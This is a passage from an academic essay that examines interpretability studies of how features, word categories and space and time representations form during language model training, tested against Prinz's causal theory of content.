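Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, had earlier followed features through training using a method called SAE-Track. They trained an autoencoder on the random network, used it as the starting point for the next checkpoint's autoencoder, and so on to the end of training. In one run on Pythia-410M, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens and each later one only 5 or 15 million. Because each autoencoder starts from the one before, a feature keeps the same entry number. Unlike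 a crosscoder, the method computes a feature's activations separately at each checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token, such as "century", from concept-level features, which respond to several related tokens. One of their concept-level features responds to both "authentication" and the code "getRole()". They also count a feature that responds to "utilize", "utilized" and "utilizing" as a weak kind of concept-level feature.

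The examples that activated each feature most strongly showed three patterns of development. Some token-level features responded to the same token throughout training, while others shifted to a different token or a broader concept. Other features had no clear pattern at first but gradually came to respond to one token or a group of related ones.

A feature for the token "firm" came to respond to a narrower range of uses during training. In the random network, the examples that activated it most strongly included "hold firm" and "landscape design firm". Between about steps 5,000 and 11,000, most of the examples shown were about companies, but one was about a firm mattress. By the end of training, all the examples shown were about companies. The feature had become more selective about the meaning of "firm", though this does not establish that it responded to other words for companies.

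To measure formation, Xu and colleagues took the 25 token positions that activated a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then measured how similar the network's activity at those positions was at each earlier checkpoint t:

Mᵢ(t) = average similarity among feature i's 25 positions − average similarity among random positions

If the average cosine similarity is 0.7 among a feature's positions and 0.2 among random ones, the feature's progress is the difference, 0.5. Token-level features usually scored high from the start, while concept-level features started lower and rose gradually before leveling off.

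We would expect token-level features to have high early scores even with random weights. If all 25 positions contain "century", they all start with the same list of numbers, so the network's activity at those positions is similar before it has learned anything. The measure also cannot detect an earlier, different response, because it uses examples from the end of training. For "firm", those examples would all be about companies, even at checkpoints where the feature responded just as strongly to firm mattresses.

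The gradual rise does not seem to result from the order in which Xu and colleagues trained the autoencoders, because the overall pattern was similar when they started from the final checkpoint and worked backwards. But other changes in Pythia are more abrupt. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that some abilities appear suddenly when a model learns which earlier tokens to draw on, and that the timing varies with the random initialization. A feature that depends on such an ability might form quickly, although even a single training step involves many passages.

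### Direction changes after the response has settled

Xu and colleagues call a feature "formed" once it has a stable meaning that lasts until the final checkpoint. A feature's direction often kept changing after it had formed. Similarly, Stecher and colleagues found that what activated a carrier at step 1,000 was already close to what activated it at the end, but its direction at step 1,000 was almost unrelated to its final direction.

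Something similar may happen with individual neurons. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) reports that a model's behavior settled while the set of neurons responsible for it kept changing.

These findings favor identifying a feature by what it responds to, much as Prinz identifies a proxytype by what it detects. But this makes "firm" harder to classify, because its response changed considerably. Someone could say either that the network replaced a feature for a token with a feature for companies, or that one feature narrowed.

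### The first activation comes before the training that forms the feature

If the dog feature was weakly active at step 0, its first tokening could occur in the first training step, before the weights change. If the incipient cause is whatever caused that tokening, it might be a passage containing "dog" or an unrelated token whose activation happened to lie in the feature's direction. In either case, the text caused the activation but did not help create the feature.

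If the incipient cause is instead whatever caused the feature to form, the answer depends on whether the weak response at step 0 already counts as the feature. If it does, the random number generator that set the initial weights caused the feature. Random number generators do not activate it in all nearby worlds, so on Prinz's conditions the feature would have no referential content, like a WATER concept that began with a dose of LSD.

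Prinz could reasonably deny that such a weak response is already a dog feature. A child's visual system responds to shapes and colors before she meets a dog, but we do not say she already has the concept DOG. If he does deny it, the cause must lie in the training that follows, and because the feature forms gradually, it is hard to pick out one part of that training as the first cause.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, provide a way to calculate each update's contribution. Take a piece of text and a feature's final direction. Let a₀ be the activity along that direction in the untrained network and a* the activity in the final one. For training with small steps, they show that approximately

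½(a₀ − a*)² ≈ η(I₁ + I₂ + … + I_M)

where η is the size of the steps and Iₜ measures how much the update at step t brings the network's response closer to its final value. An update that moves the response further away makes a negative contribution. The sum covers every step, and the first has no special place in it.

The earliest updates may be especially poor evidence of what a feature will come to represent. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) analyzes a simple network with one set of weights that forms features and another that produces the output. The correction to the first set passes through the second, whose values start out random, so the correction is random noise at first. The same would hold for language models if they behave similarly.

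Rofin and colleagues also show that a feature can form because of prediction errors elsewhere in the text. In "The dog, which had slept all afternoon, barked", an error in predicting "barked" can change how the network processes "dog". Errors at other positions can change it too, because the network uses the same weights at every position. So even within one passage, the token that activates a feature may not be what causes the feature to change.

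### Counting only the updates that stabilize a feature

A defender of Prinz could say that only the updates that give a feature its stable response count as its incipient cause. This would exclude the random weights and accidental activations at step 0, as well as later updates that only rotate the feature's direction.

Some of the stabilizing updates would come from passages that the feature is not about. A passage about a firm mattress, for example, presumably helped narrow the "firm" feature by weakening its response to that use of the word. Prinz's covariance condition can exclude such passages because the narrowed feature no longer responds strongly to them.

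It is harder to say when a feature has become stable. Xu and colleagues count a feature as formed only if its meaning lasts until the final checkpoint. If training had ended at step 1,000, a feature that still responded to "firm" in several senses might have counted as formed from the start. Because training continued, that early period counts as before the feature formed. The cause of the feature's content at step 1,000 would then depend on later training, which is odd for a theory that relies on a first cause.

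The defender could avoid this by requiring a feature's response to stay nearly the same for a fixed period, such as 10,000 steps. Later training then could not change what had counted as the feature's cause. But the length of the period and the amount of change allowed would both be arbitrary. Fodor likewise objected that the end of Dretske's learning period is arbitrary.

An arbitrary boundary is harmless when every reasonable choice gives the same answer. A feature that responds to "century" throughout training has much the same causes wherever we draw the boundary. For a feature that responds to "firm", the incipient cause is text that uses the word in several senses if we draw the boundary early, but a later boundary also includes the training that separated the sense meaning a company from the sense used to describe a mattress.

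## Features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia and BLOOM

It was hard to say whether the "firm" feature had narrowed or the network had replaced it. The same uncertainty applies to the features that help a model choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "the dogs". Bayazit and colleagues compared these features at early and late checkpoints. Most of the early features they could interpret respond to particular words and endings, while many later ones respond to whole classes of words.

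### Measuring a feature's effect on agreement

Bayazit and colleagues used versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about 1 billion weights. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the activity of each model's middle layer. For Pythia, their main crosscoder covers the checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, which are roughly step 500, step 2,000 and the end of training. They chose the early checkpoints because the model was changing quickly at that stage. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, its accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90%.

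The sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. Given "The octopi", the model should assign a higher probability to "have" than to "has". Some cases are harder because another noun comes just before the verb, as in "The granddaughters of every customer".

To measure how much a feature helps, they start from

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

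which is lower when the model does better. A feature's indirect effect is the amount by which m rises when the feature's activation is set to zero. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.3 and "has" 0.1, so that m = log(0.1/0.3) ≈ −1.1. If the two verbs become equally probable without the feature, m rises to 0 and the indirect effect is 1.1. Removing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, by calculating how fast m changes at ten points as the activation falls to zero.

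The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are a feature's average effects at the three checkpoints, its scores are

(|e₁|, |e₂|, |e₃|) / (|e₁| + |e₂| + |e₃|)

For example, the absolute values of the effects 0.11, −0.02 and 0.07 add up to 0.20, and dividing each by that total gives scores of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35. The minus sign is lost, so the scores do not show whether a feature helped or hurt. They also do not show how large its effects were, or when it formed, since a feature could exist at 1 billion tokens without yet affecting verbs.

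### From "-ans" to plural nouns

Bayazit and colleagues labeled the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. These are some of Pythia's:

| What the feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for professions in the arts | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
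| Plural nouns, mostly for humans | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The "-ans" feature responds to the end of "vans" as well as to the ends of names. It presumably helps with agreement because many words with this ending are plural, but vans and Americans don't belong to a common kind. The "man" feature also responds to "manned aircraft", and a similar feature in another of the crosscoders makes the model predict the rest of "manhood" or "Manhattan". These features respond to their tokens wherever they occur, as a dog feature would if it responded to "hot dog".

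By 4 billion tokens of training, a feature for words such as "people", "students" and "bloggers" has a large share of its effect. By the end of training, there is a feature for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance". Bayazit and colleagues describe this as a shift from specific tokens to more abstract grammatical classes.

The full lists are less orderly. Pythia already had the feature for professions in the arts at 1 billion tokens. In a separate crosscoder for only the first two checkpoints, a feature for plural nouns that refer to groups of people had almost all of its effect at the earlier checkpoint. One OLMo feature, for nouns formed from verbs, had an effect only at the earliest of the model's three checkpoints, at 4 billion tokens. Two of the nine features specific to Pythia's final checkpoint respond to line breaks, which are not very abstract.

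The labels may also exaggerate the shift. The annotators did not see the scores, which guards against one kind of bias. But early features are generally harder to interpret, and features that respond to a single word are the easiest to label. If some of the unlabeled early features responded to something broader, the labeled ones would make early features look more tied to tokens than they were.

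Using gradients to estimate effects seems to be a smaller problem. Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates by removing the top ten features for each type of sentence, one at a time, and comparing the effects at pairs of checkpoints. The rankings by measured and estimated effects agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo.

Even if the shift is real, a feature can become less dependent on particular tokens without being about anything outside language. "Reactions" and "performance" both name things that happen, but the label describes how English forms the words. The feature for "people" and "students" is a better candidate for representing a kind of thing in the world. Those words take plural verbs because of English grammar, but they often come before "said" because people talk. Under Ryder's rule, a feature is about whatever explains the correlations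 that tuned it, so this one could be about grammar, people or both. Running "the student" and "the tables" through the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens would help distinguish these possibilities. If the feature responded to "student" but not "tables", its response would depend more on the noun being human than on it being plural.

The agreement test measures only the grammatical side, and it tends to miss features that track a kind of thing regardless of number. A dog feature that responded equally to "dog" and "dogs", for example, would give the model little help in choosing between "is" and "are", so it would rarely reach the top ten.

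### Did the early features change, or did new ones take their place?

Few of the 100 features with the largest effects matter mainly at both 1 billion and 286 billion tokens, and those that do often respond to line breaks, punctuation or apparently random tokens. Neighboring checkpoints share more features, and some features matter at all three checkpoints. But many have almost all of their effect at either 4 billion or 286 billion tokens.

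The simplest explanation is that many later features are new. If so, their first causes are in text that the model processed after its first billion tokens, and the origins of the "-ans" feature have no special bearing on what the later features represent. This explanation fits Ge and colleagues' finding that most emergent features begin to form around step 1,000, about twice as far into training as the 1-billion-token checkpoint.

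It would also help Prinz with the case of the alligator and the crocodiles, where he needed a reason other than a change in reference to think that John had formed a new concept. In Pythia, the "-ans" feature and the feature for plural nouns have separate entries in the crosscoder's dictionary, which seems to be the kind of reason he needed.

However, they would have separate entries even if one had gradually turned into the other. A crosscoder computes a single set of activations for all its checkpoints, so no entry can respond to "-ans" at the first checkpoint and to plural nouns in general at the second. The crosscoder would have to represent a feature that broadened in this way as one feature fading while another grew. The method of Xu and colleagues does not share activations between checkpoints and did find features that broadened, so it would be a fairer test of whether the agreement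 features did too.

Someone who identifies features by what they respond to, as Prinz identifies proxytypes, could answer that there is nothing left to test, because any change in what a feature responds to replaces it with a different feature. John's problem then never arises in a network, but only because of how we have chosen to count features. If a feature for "-ists" came to respond to "-ans" as well, we would have to count it as a new feature with a new first cause. The first cause would also contribute little, because we would need to know what a feature responds to now before we knew which feature's history to look at.

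The way Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders may make features look newer than they are. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied the same kind of crosscoder, which penalizes long directions. They compared the model Gemma 2 2B before and after training for conversation, and looked at features that seemed to exist only afterward.

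They identified two ways in which such a feature could really be present in both versions. If it contributes only a little to the earlier version, the crosscoder may shrink its direction there to zero, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small loss of accuracy. Or the earlier version may carry the same information in a combination of other features. In Pythia, for instance, one entry represents plural nouns for humans at 4 billion tokens, but at 1 billion the same information might be spread over entries for "-ists", "-ans", "people" and "men".

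To check for this, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed exclusive to the later version and calculated how much of it would best account for the earlier version's activity. This amount should be close to zero for a truly exclusive feature, but for many it was not. The problems largely disappeared with another type of crosscoder, which keeps only the strongest features instead of penalizing the lengths of their directions. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses that type for the same reason.

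Relative indirect effects have the same problem. If the crosscoder has shrunk a feature's direction to zero at some checkpoint, switching the feature off changes nothing there, so its share is zero. Some features that seem to begin at 4 billion tokens may therefore have been present earlier. But Pythia at 1 billion tokens differs far more from the finished model than Gemma's two versions differ from each other, so more of the apparent differences are likely to be real.

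The "man" feature has 52% of its effect at the first checkpoint, 1% at the second and 46% at the third. It may have lasted throughout, with other features temporarily serving the same function. If it instead disappeared and formed again, it would have two first causes, and Prinz's theory does not explain which of them would count. The crosscoder gives the feature one entry in either case.

### Features shared across languages

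Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of the multilingual model BLOOM after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. For each of six languages, they found the ten features with the largest effects on agreement, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap was moderate at first, fell slightly at 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy had barely changed since 55 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the others.

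They conclude that features for single languages merge into features for several. The growth in overlap is weak evidence for this, because few of the features that account for it have an identifiable meaning. At least seven features that matter almost only at the last checkpoint appear on both the English and French lists. Two of them respond to brackets and other punctuation, and the annotators could not label the other five. Most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages also comes from punctuation and brackets.

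Individual features do not clearly show merging either. One responds to "that" only in English, and another responds to words such as "that", "who" and "que" in five languages. Both had substantial effects at all three checkpoints, so the first did not simply merge into the second. Contrary to what one would expect from merging, a feature for plural nouns in all six languages had 83% of its effect at 6 billion tokens and 3% at 341 billion.

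One shared feature represents what Bayazit and colleagues call a "boss" concept. The passages that activated it most were in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, and contained words such as "chief", "chefs", "jefe", "chefe" and the Hindi "mukhya". Its scores at the three checkpoints were 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, so it mattered about equally at each. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that it ranked so highly because words for bosses are common in the test sentences.

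No single token could account for this range of words. "Chefs" and "chefe" might share a token, depending on how BLOOM divides them, but "jefe" does not contain "chef", and Hindi uses a different script. The feature is therefore not tied to one token, unlike the "man" feature, which responds to the same token whatever it means.

It is less clear that the words have bosses in common. "Mukhya" is usually an adjective meaning "main" or "chief", so the feature may respond to rank or importance rather than specifically to people in charge. A "boss" feature in another of the crosscoders also makes the model more likely to predict a word for "of", such as the "do" in "chefe do departamento", so it may respond partly to a kind of noun phrase. A sentence like "She runs the department and approves everyone's leave" would be a good test, because it is about a boss but has no word for one.

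Even if the feature passed, it could be about text rather than bosses. BLOOM could have learned to group these words because they occur in similar contexts, near words for staff, offices and departments, and because some documents exist in several languages. Those contexts are similar partly because bosses do much the same things in different countries, which under Ryder's rule is a reason to think the feature is about bosses. But Prinz's two conditions don't favor bosses over passages about bosses, just as they didn't favor dogs over passages about dogs.

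The examples in all these languages were chosen using the three checkpoints together, so the feature may have responded only to French at 6 billion tokens or earlier, and to the other languages only later. If its first cause was text, a feature that began with French text has a different first cause from one that began with several languages at once, and Prinz would have to explain why the feature that began with French is not still about French words. If its first cause was bosses, the language they appeared in makes no difference, just as a child can form the concept DOG from a dog in any country.

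## Word categories in Pythia's output vectors

A language model's last step is to turn its internal state into a score for every token that could come next. The matrix that does this, called the readout, has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in Pythia. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked these vectors during training to find when those for one category of words, such as words for animals, begin to differ from the rest.

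If h is the model's last internal state and wᵥ is the vector for token v, the token's score is the dot product h · wᵥ, which is high when the two point in similar directions. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes the vector by

Δwᵥ = −η (pᵥ − yᵥ) h

where η sets the size of the change and pᵥ − yᵥ is the token's error, its predicted probability minus its correct one. The vector of the token that came next therefore moves toward h, while every other token's vector moves slightly away. "Horse" and "goat" both follow text like "She fed the", so training pulls their vectors toward similar internal states.

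Each readout vector belongs to a single token by design, and training arranges these vectors relative to one another. If the vectors for animal words such as "horse" come to share a direction, an internal state along that direction will raise the scores of all the animal words together. This would be useful when an animal word is likely to come next, which is not quite the same as when the text is about an animal.

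### A probe for animal words

The categories come from WordNet, a large database of English words. According to *Watset* (2018), the lexicographers who built WordNet used them to order word senses by theme. He and colleagues assigned a word to a category only if at least 60% of its senses belonged there, and kept the 35 categories that had at least 20 single-token words or spelling variants. These include noun, verb and adverb categories.

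For each category and checkpoint, they trained a probe on two thirds of the readout vectors and tested it on the rest. The animal probe is trained to find a direction that separates the animal words from every other token in the vocabulary. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on animal words and its accuracy on other tokens. A probe that labeled every token a non-animal would score 0.5, even though nearly all its labels would be correct.

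In Pythia-160M, the median score over the 35 categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. A category counted as decodable if it scored at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 more than before training, at three checkpoints in a row, which is a modest standard. All 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000, and 33 of them had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. In Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512.

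He and colleagues considered several ways in which a probe could succeed without detecting anything about the category:

- Animal words might be alike in frequency or length. A second probe received only such facts about each token, including the length of its vector and whether it began with a space. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the median score of the readout probes was higher.
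- Any set of tokens with similar frequencies and lengths might be separable. The researchers therefore probed random sets matched on these properties, and also shuffled the category labels among similar tokens. By step 1,000, all 35 real categories scored above the 95th percentile of both controls.
- The probe might recognize "Dog" in the test because it had trained on "dog". With all the variants of a word kept on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841, and 34 categories were still decodable by step 1,000. The exception, a category of nouns for relations, stayed at 0.500 throughout, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants.

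The first control weakens the evidence from before step 512. Nineteen categories became decodable at step 256, but frequency and similar properties might still explain the median score at that step.

None of the controls matches words by part of speech. If nouns made up a quarter of the tokens outside the animal category, a probe that accepted every noun and nothing else would accept all the animal words and reject three quarters of the other tokens. Its score would be (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875, which is as high as the median He and colleagues found, even though the probe would not distinguish animal words from other nouns. The matched random sets would not reveal this, because they contain a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words. Training a probe to separate animal nouns from other nouns would be a better test.

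### Similar words and related words

Comparing the vectors with people's judgments of meaning avoids part of this problem, because many of the words compared are the same part of speech. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) measured how well the distances between word vectors agreed with people's ratings of word pairs, at 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of an OLMo model. They mainly report results for the input vectors, which represent tokens as text enters the model, but the output vectors behaved similarly.

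On one set of 999 rated word pairs, the agreement came close to its final level within 10,000 steps. Agreement with grammatical groupings, such as parts of speech, also rose early in Pythia, then fell slightly and leveled off. These changes came later in training than those found with the WordNet probes, but the probes have a looser criterion. A probe can succeed once the vectors for animal words shift slightly in one direction, whereas matching the ratings also requires the vector for "car" to be closer to the one for "truck" than to those for less similar words.

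Papadimitriou and Prince also compared Pythia's distances with ratings of words' similarity and relatedness. "Car" and "truck" are similar, while "car" and "road" are related but name very different things. At the end of training, the distances had a correlation of 0.56 with the similarity ratings and only 0.21 with the relatedness ratings. For GloVe, an older program that builds word vectors from counts of which words occur near one another, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50.

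Pythia's vectors therefore record more than which words appear together. They may group "car" with "truck" because both words name vehicles, or because both fit the same gaps in sentences, such as the one after "He parked the", where "road" does not fit. A model that predicts the next token should learn from text alone which words fit the same gaps.

### Shared kinds or shared contexts

The WordNet result has the same two explanations. WordNet sorts words by what they denote, but words for similar things also tend to occur in similar text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, worked out how much of WordNet's structure this would put into a model's vectors. For each pair of words i and j, they calculated

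M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. M is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance would predict. On average, it fell roughly exponentially as the number of links between the words in WordNet grew. The curve they fitted gives about 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", which are one link apart, 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", two links apart, and 0.01 for "bird" and "flower", four links apart.

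Nava and Wyart then proved that if M depends only on this distance and shrinks as it grows, vectors computed from M reproduce the tree. The vectors' main directions of variation separate the broadest branches first, such as plants from animals, then finer ones, such as birds from fish. The output vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google model, matched this pattern much better than the same vectors with their words shuffled. The proof does not cover how language models are actually trained, and the tests left out ambiguous words. A separate analysis, *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), finds that models learn the strongest patterns in such data first, which may be why broad categories appear so early.

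So we would still expect a model that learned only which words go with which to pass the WordNet probe. Animals are still relevant, because "bird" and "fish" probably share more contexts than "bird" and "flower" due to what birds and fish have in common. The same question arises about how models arrange place names.

We can separate the two explanations by testing words that are used like animal names but don't name a real kind of animal. "Unicorn" is a good candidate because there are no unicorns, but writers use the word much as they use "horse", in sentences about manes, hooves and riders. A probe trained only on real animals should classify "unicorn" as an animal if the vectors follow context, but not if they follow membership in a real kind.

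Only one of these outcomes would be informative, because a probe that rejected "unicorn" might just be responding to a difference in context, since people also write that unicorns are mythical. "Unicorn" is also a poor test on its own because it is rare. Papadimitriou and Prince found that only the hundred most frequent words entirely lost the pattern of their random starting vectors, so "unicorn" might be out of place because of where its vector started. A fair test would compare it with an equally rare real animal and include cases like "coral", which names an animal but often occurs in text about reefs, jewelry and colors. If "unicorn" is not a single token in Pythia, "dragon" could take its place.

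Under the update formula, training on "The knight rode the unicorn" moves the vector for "unicorn" toward the model's internal state after "The knight rode the". If the sentence ended with "horse" instead, the vector for "horse" would move the same way. Neither calculation depends on whether the animal exists, so it would be surprising if the probe rejected "unicorn" for being imaginary.

Even so, a probe that accepted "unicorn" would show what the arrangement follows but not its more distant causes. Unicorns, like dragons, cannot have caused anything in the network, but horses could have helped cause the vector for "unicorn", because people based their descriptions of unicorns on horses. As with the dog feature, Prinz's conditions would not determine whether the direction shared by the animal words is about animals or about text.

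### Internal states ahead of outputs

The other main finding of He and colleagues concerns when a model learns something. Researchers often use a model's outputs to judge this, as Chang and Bergen did with their learning curves for words. But outputs also depend on the readout, which is still changing early in training. A token's score can therefore rise because the internal state has changed, because the token's output vector has changed, or both.

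To separate these, He and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is". They compared how often the model gave the right verb the higher score with how well a probe on the last internal state could tell whether the subject was singular or plural. They tested the probe on nouns it had not trained on, so it could not succeed by memorizing that "keys" is plural.

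By step 512, the probe was close to perfect, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. Probes that received only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers, also stayed near chance. By step 1,000, the next checkpoint, the model's choices had improved. Dating the feature by the model's outputs therefore places it too late, by up to several hundred steps. That is a small part of a 143,000-step run, but it covers much of the period in which the WordNet categories appear.

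The delay also affects the agreement features that Bayazit and colleagues studied. At their first Pythia checkpoint, around step 500, a feature for plural nouns could have been present while hardly affecting the model's choice of verb. In that case, it would have seemed to begin at their next checkpoint, around step 2,000.

However, the probe does not show that a single feature for plural subjects existed at step 512, because it can combine weak signals from across the whole internal state, including signals that the model never uses. On some tasks, a probe can succeed even before training. A probe for which of two people in a story had received a gift scored about 0.93 on the random network, so it matters that the probe for subject number started much lower.

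The readout only partly explains the delay. He and colleagues also scored the internal states from step 512 with the readouts of other checkpoints. Even the best of these readouts performed at chance, so using one from slightly later in training would not have been enough. The internal states probably had to change as well, until they represented number along a direction that the readout could use.

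An experiment with small models shows that the readout's learning speed affects when its features peak. He and colleagues trained models with 31 million weights from the same random start, on the same text in the same order, and varied only how fast the readout learned. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 in the slowest version and at step 32 in the fastest, where the readout learned 16 times as fast. The fastest model's outputs also caught up with its internal states sooner. After 10 billion tokens, the models predicted text about equally well.

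This makes it hard to identify a feature's first cause from when the feature formed. These models processed about 200 million tokens between steps 32 and 128, so the passages just before the peak were different in each version. But a change in the learning rate is unlikely to have changed what the features were about, so the kinds of passage that built them matter more than which passages came first.

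### Leaving out the earliest checkpoints

The features in that experiment come from a crosscoder that He and colleagues fitted to the readout vectors instead of the network's activity. As in other crosscoders, the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint shows how strong the feature is there.

In Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout's features were "early-decaying", meaning they were strong within about the first 60 steps and much weaker after step 2,000. He et al. suggest that these features may reflect a stage when the model predicts from the frequencies of single tokens, and that later features take over as it learns to use context.

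But the 24% depends on which checkpoints the crosscoder receives. When He and colleagues fitted a new one to the same model, using only checkpoints from step 256 onward, the share fell to 0.02%. In the first crosscoder, about 25% of the features still counted as early-decaying when the researchers considered only their strength from step 256 onward, so earlier fading does not explain the drop. The second crosscoder could have captured the same decline, but it represented the same vectors with features that mostly lasted.

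A likely reason is that nine of the first crosscoder's 32 checkpoints came before step 256, when the vectors were still close to their random starting values. To rebuild these early vectors accurately, the crosscoder had to use part of its dictionary to represent those values. Some early-decaying features may therefore represent random starting values that training gradually overwrote, rather than token frequencies.

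The share of features that begin early and fade also varies with the crosscoder's settings, from about 7% to 46% for Pythia-160M. The timing of the readout's main reorganization is much better supported than any estimate of that share. It fell between steps 512 and about 1,600 in 20 of the 21 crosscoders that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia models.

Crosscoders fitted to a network's activity could have the same problem. Ge and colleagues included the random network among their checkpoints, but Bayazit and colleagues left it out of their main crosscoder for Pythia, so a difference between their early features could come from the choice of checkpoints. Researchers would need to refit the crosscoder with different checkpoints and see whether a feature's earliest form is still there before treating that form as evidence of the feature's first cause.

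## Places, dates and facts: what co-occurrence explains

Shared contexts could account for the word categories in Pythia's readout. Places and dates look harder to explain this way, because researchers can recover something like a map of the world from a language model's activity. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this with Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They took the map as evidence that such models learn representations that reflect the real world, and not only "superficial statistics".

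### Reading a map from a model's activity

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and made separate sets for the United States and New York City. For dates, they used 37,539 historical figures, along with songs, films, books and newspaper headlines. They gave the model each name and recorded the model's activity at the name's last token.

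Let A be a table with one row of activity for each name, and Y the true coordinates or dates. The probe is the matrix W that minimizes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large entries in W, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual names. Gurnee and Tegmark tested each probe on names it had not trained on. Its score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

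| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. The Pythia models did considerably worse than Llama-2, perhaps because they trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 trained on 2 trillion.

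Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might be in the probe rather than the model. If the model only had a separate feature for each country, the probe could learn each country's latitude from its training examples and place every French town at the center of France. To check this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. By chance, this share would be 0.5. For the largest model, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

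They also found single neurons that track dates. When they held one such neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out. So the model uses at least some of this information.

### Word vectors contain much of the same map

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the tests on places and historical figures with static word vectors, such as those from GloVe, which assigns each word one fixed vector. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. Probes on these vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. His own probes on Llama-2-7B scored 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

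Most of Llama-2's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of each place's country scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so a score of 0.88 requires very little information about where places lie within a country. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every set of vectors and both language models did worse than guessing that continent's average position. His test is harsher than Gurnee and Tegmark's, which left out a country but kept its neighbors in the training set.

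Llama-2-7B does seem to encode some geographic detail beyond a place's country. Barenholtz removed everything in the model's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, the new probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at 0.55.

Part of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous names. A word vector for "Birmingham" blends the city in England with the one in Alabama. Barenholtz therefore also tested a program that gives each Wikipedia article its own vector. The article vectors scored 0.79 for coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B, while averaged word vectors from the same program scored 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude. Llama-2-7B was still more precise, with half of its predictions within about 760 kilometers of the true location, compared with 2,450 kilometers for the article vectors.

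Static vectors show that co-occurrence is enough for a rough map, but they leave open why it produces this kind of geometry.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that is easiest to follow for the months of the year. It uses the same measure M as Nava and Wyart, which is positive when two words occur near each other more often than by chance. Programs such as word2vec in effect choose vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to their M. The values of M for all pairs of months therefore largely determine how the months' vectors are arranged.

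In Wikipedia, M for two months depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. For example, it is about the same for January and March as for June and August. Let C(d) be the value of M for months that are d apart, where d runs from 0 to 6 because the calendar wraps around.

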